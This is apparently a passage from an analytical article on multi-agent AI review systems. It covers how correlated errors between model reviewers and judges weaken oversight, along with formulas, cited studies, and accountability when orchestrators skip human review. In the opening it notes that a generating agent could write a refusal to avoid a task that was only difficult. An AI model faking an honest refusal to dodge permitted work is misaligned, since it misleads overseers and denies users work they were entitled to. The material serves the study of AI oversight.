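The Corroborator blocked the invented review and the Critic gave the bare list a low score, so the best remaining option was an honest refusal with useful alternatives. Neither reviewer would have been enough alone. The Critic could not see the source, so it could not tell whether the task was impossible. A Composer could have written the same refusal to avoid a task that was only difficult, and only the Corroborator could have detected this.

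Waites overstates the case in saying that nobody instructed the system to refuse and that no agent had an individual incentive to do so. The Composer's prompt explicitly forbade fabrication, and the Critic rewarded the refusal with a high score. The Composer also had access to writing about institutional design, which may have influenced its response, though Waites reports a similar progression in an earlier project without that material.

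The study had no control group. Waites did not give the same tasks to a single agent, or to a version in which the Critic could open the sources but was told not to, so the results cannot separate the effects of restricted information and repeated feedback. All the agents came from one model family, and people supervised the projects throughout. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, and the 474 projects include that work. Waites acknowledges these limits and proposes both missing comparisons as next steps.

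### When reviewers miss the same fault

The case for several reviewers usually assumes that they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two reviewers both miss a fault:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

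| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

With independent reviewers, the second catches four fifths of what the first missed. With identical ones, it catches nothing more.

Adding reviewers does not solve the problem if they all miss some of the same faults. Suppose every reviewer misses the same 10% of faults and has an independent one-in-nine chance of missing each of the others. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall. Two reviewers together miss 11.1% and three miss 10.1%, but adding more cannot bring the rate below 10%.

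Waites's reviewers have different jobs, which changes the calculation. The Critic has no sources, so it can seldom recognise an unsupported claim. If it misses all such claims and the Corroborator misses 20%, then 20% get past both, regardless of how correlated their errors are. The system therefore has roughly one check on evidence and one on argument, rather than two on each.

The most important correlation here is between the mistakes the Composer makes and those the Corroborator misses. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that the generator it checks tends to make. That is a risk here because both agents run on Claude models.

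### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone. More worryingly, the more accurate models were, the more often they agreed on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

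Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

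Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but on a different test with clear right answers the panel was worth only 1.99 votes.

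An overseer who relies on the average correlation between models can also underestimate how often a fault gets past all of them. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 frontier models were all wrong together on 3.3% of questions, about 30 times the 0.11% predicted from the average correlation between pairs.

### Whether a different model helps

Using reviewers from different model families, the obvious remedy, may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to infer each model's judgement of a claim from its internal state. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose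 slightly.

The formula shows why the gain is so small. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of faults both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. On these figures, choosing more accurate reviewers helps more than choosing less correlated ones.

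Errors may overlap less in realistic work than in multiple-choice tests. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), frontier models from three companies checked whether agents had met a list of requirements. The models' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, and each model erred a fifth of the time, the correlation between their errors would be only about 0.1 to 0.2.

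An experiment on reviewing documents and code is closer to Waites's system. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-written work containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review combined with one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. In the mixed pair, the reviewers found 56 and 64 errors and missed the same 65. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, so the misses had a correlation of about 0.3.

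Song's results also suggest that restricting what a reviewer saw did less to make reviews independent than using a different model. When the same model reviewed the work with and without the original conversation, the errors it found overlapped by 59.9%, about as much as in repeated reviews under the same conditions. The errors found by different models overlapped by only 37% to 46%. This is weak evidence against Waites's approach, because none of Song's reviewers had sources to check, and Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews against the models' raw output.

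An overseer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each reviewer a claim and its opposite, such as "rents rose faster than wages" and "rents did not rise faster than wages", in separate requests. If two reviewers accept both statements, they share at least one error. The test misses cases where both reviewers consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

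### Who answers for the result

Using models from several companies may make reviewers' errors more varied, but it can also obscure who is responsible for the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes between the boundary where work passes from one system to another and the boundary of accountability, which determines who must keep evidence, approve the result and defend it afterwards. An orchestrator that uses services from many firms can easily change where work is handed over without changing who is accountable for it.

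In their theory, a company can safely buy a service as a separate component if its output is easy to check and the supplier can take responsibility for it. Extracting figures from a standard document usually meets both conditions, but approving a company's accounts meets neither. AI tools can retrieve invoices and flag anomalies, but the auditor still has to judge the evidence and sign the conclusion. Other work falls in between. A manufacturer might buy a risk score for a new supplier from an outside firm but keep the decision to approve that supplier.

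Suppose the manufacturer's orchestrator uses one firm to read a supplier's documents and another to score the risk. The first firm overlooks a subsidiary under sanctions, so the second returns a low score. The orchestrator is prompted to skip human review when the score is low, and the supplier gets a contract. The trace may show that the document reader made the first mistake, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the contract. The orchestrator might also choose different firms on the next run, so the manufacturer needs to record which firm handled each step, along with the result.

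The instruction to skip human review is an example of what Hydari and Muzaffar call "rule debt". A company's approval rules were once in software that had an owner, tests and a history of changes. When someone rewrites a rule as a sentence in a prompt, the rule may have none of these, and the company will eventually have to find it, test it and reconcile it with official policy. Hydari and Muzaffar support their theory with six illustrations chosen for contrast, not with data, so it is unknown how quickly such rules accumulate.

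Waites's system avoids most of this problem. Its access rules are in published code with a change history, and Waites takes full responsibility for the system and the research. That is much easier when one person has designed every role and holds all the logs. If the Corroborator were an outside company's service, Waites could still deny the Critic access to the sources, but would have to trust the company's account of how it checked the claims.
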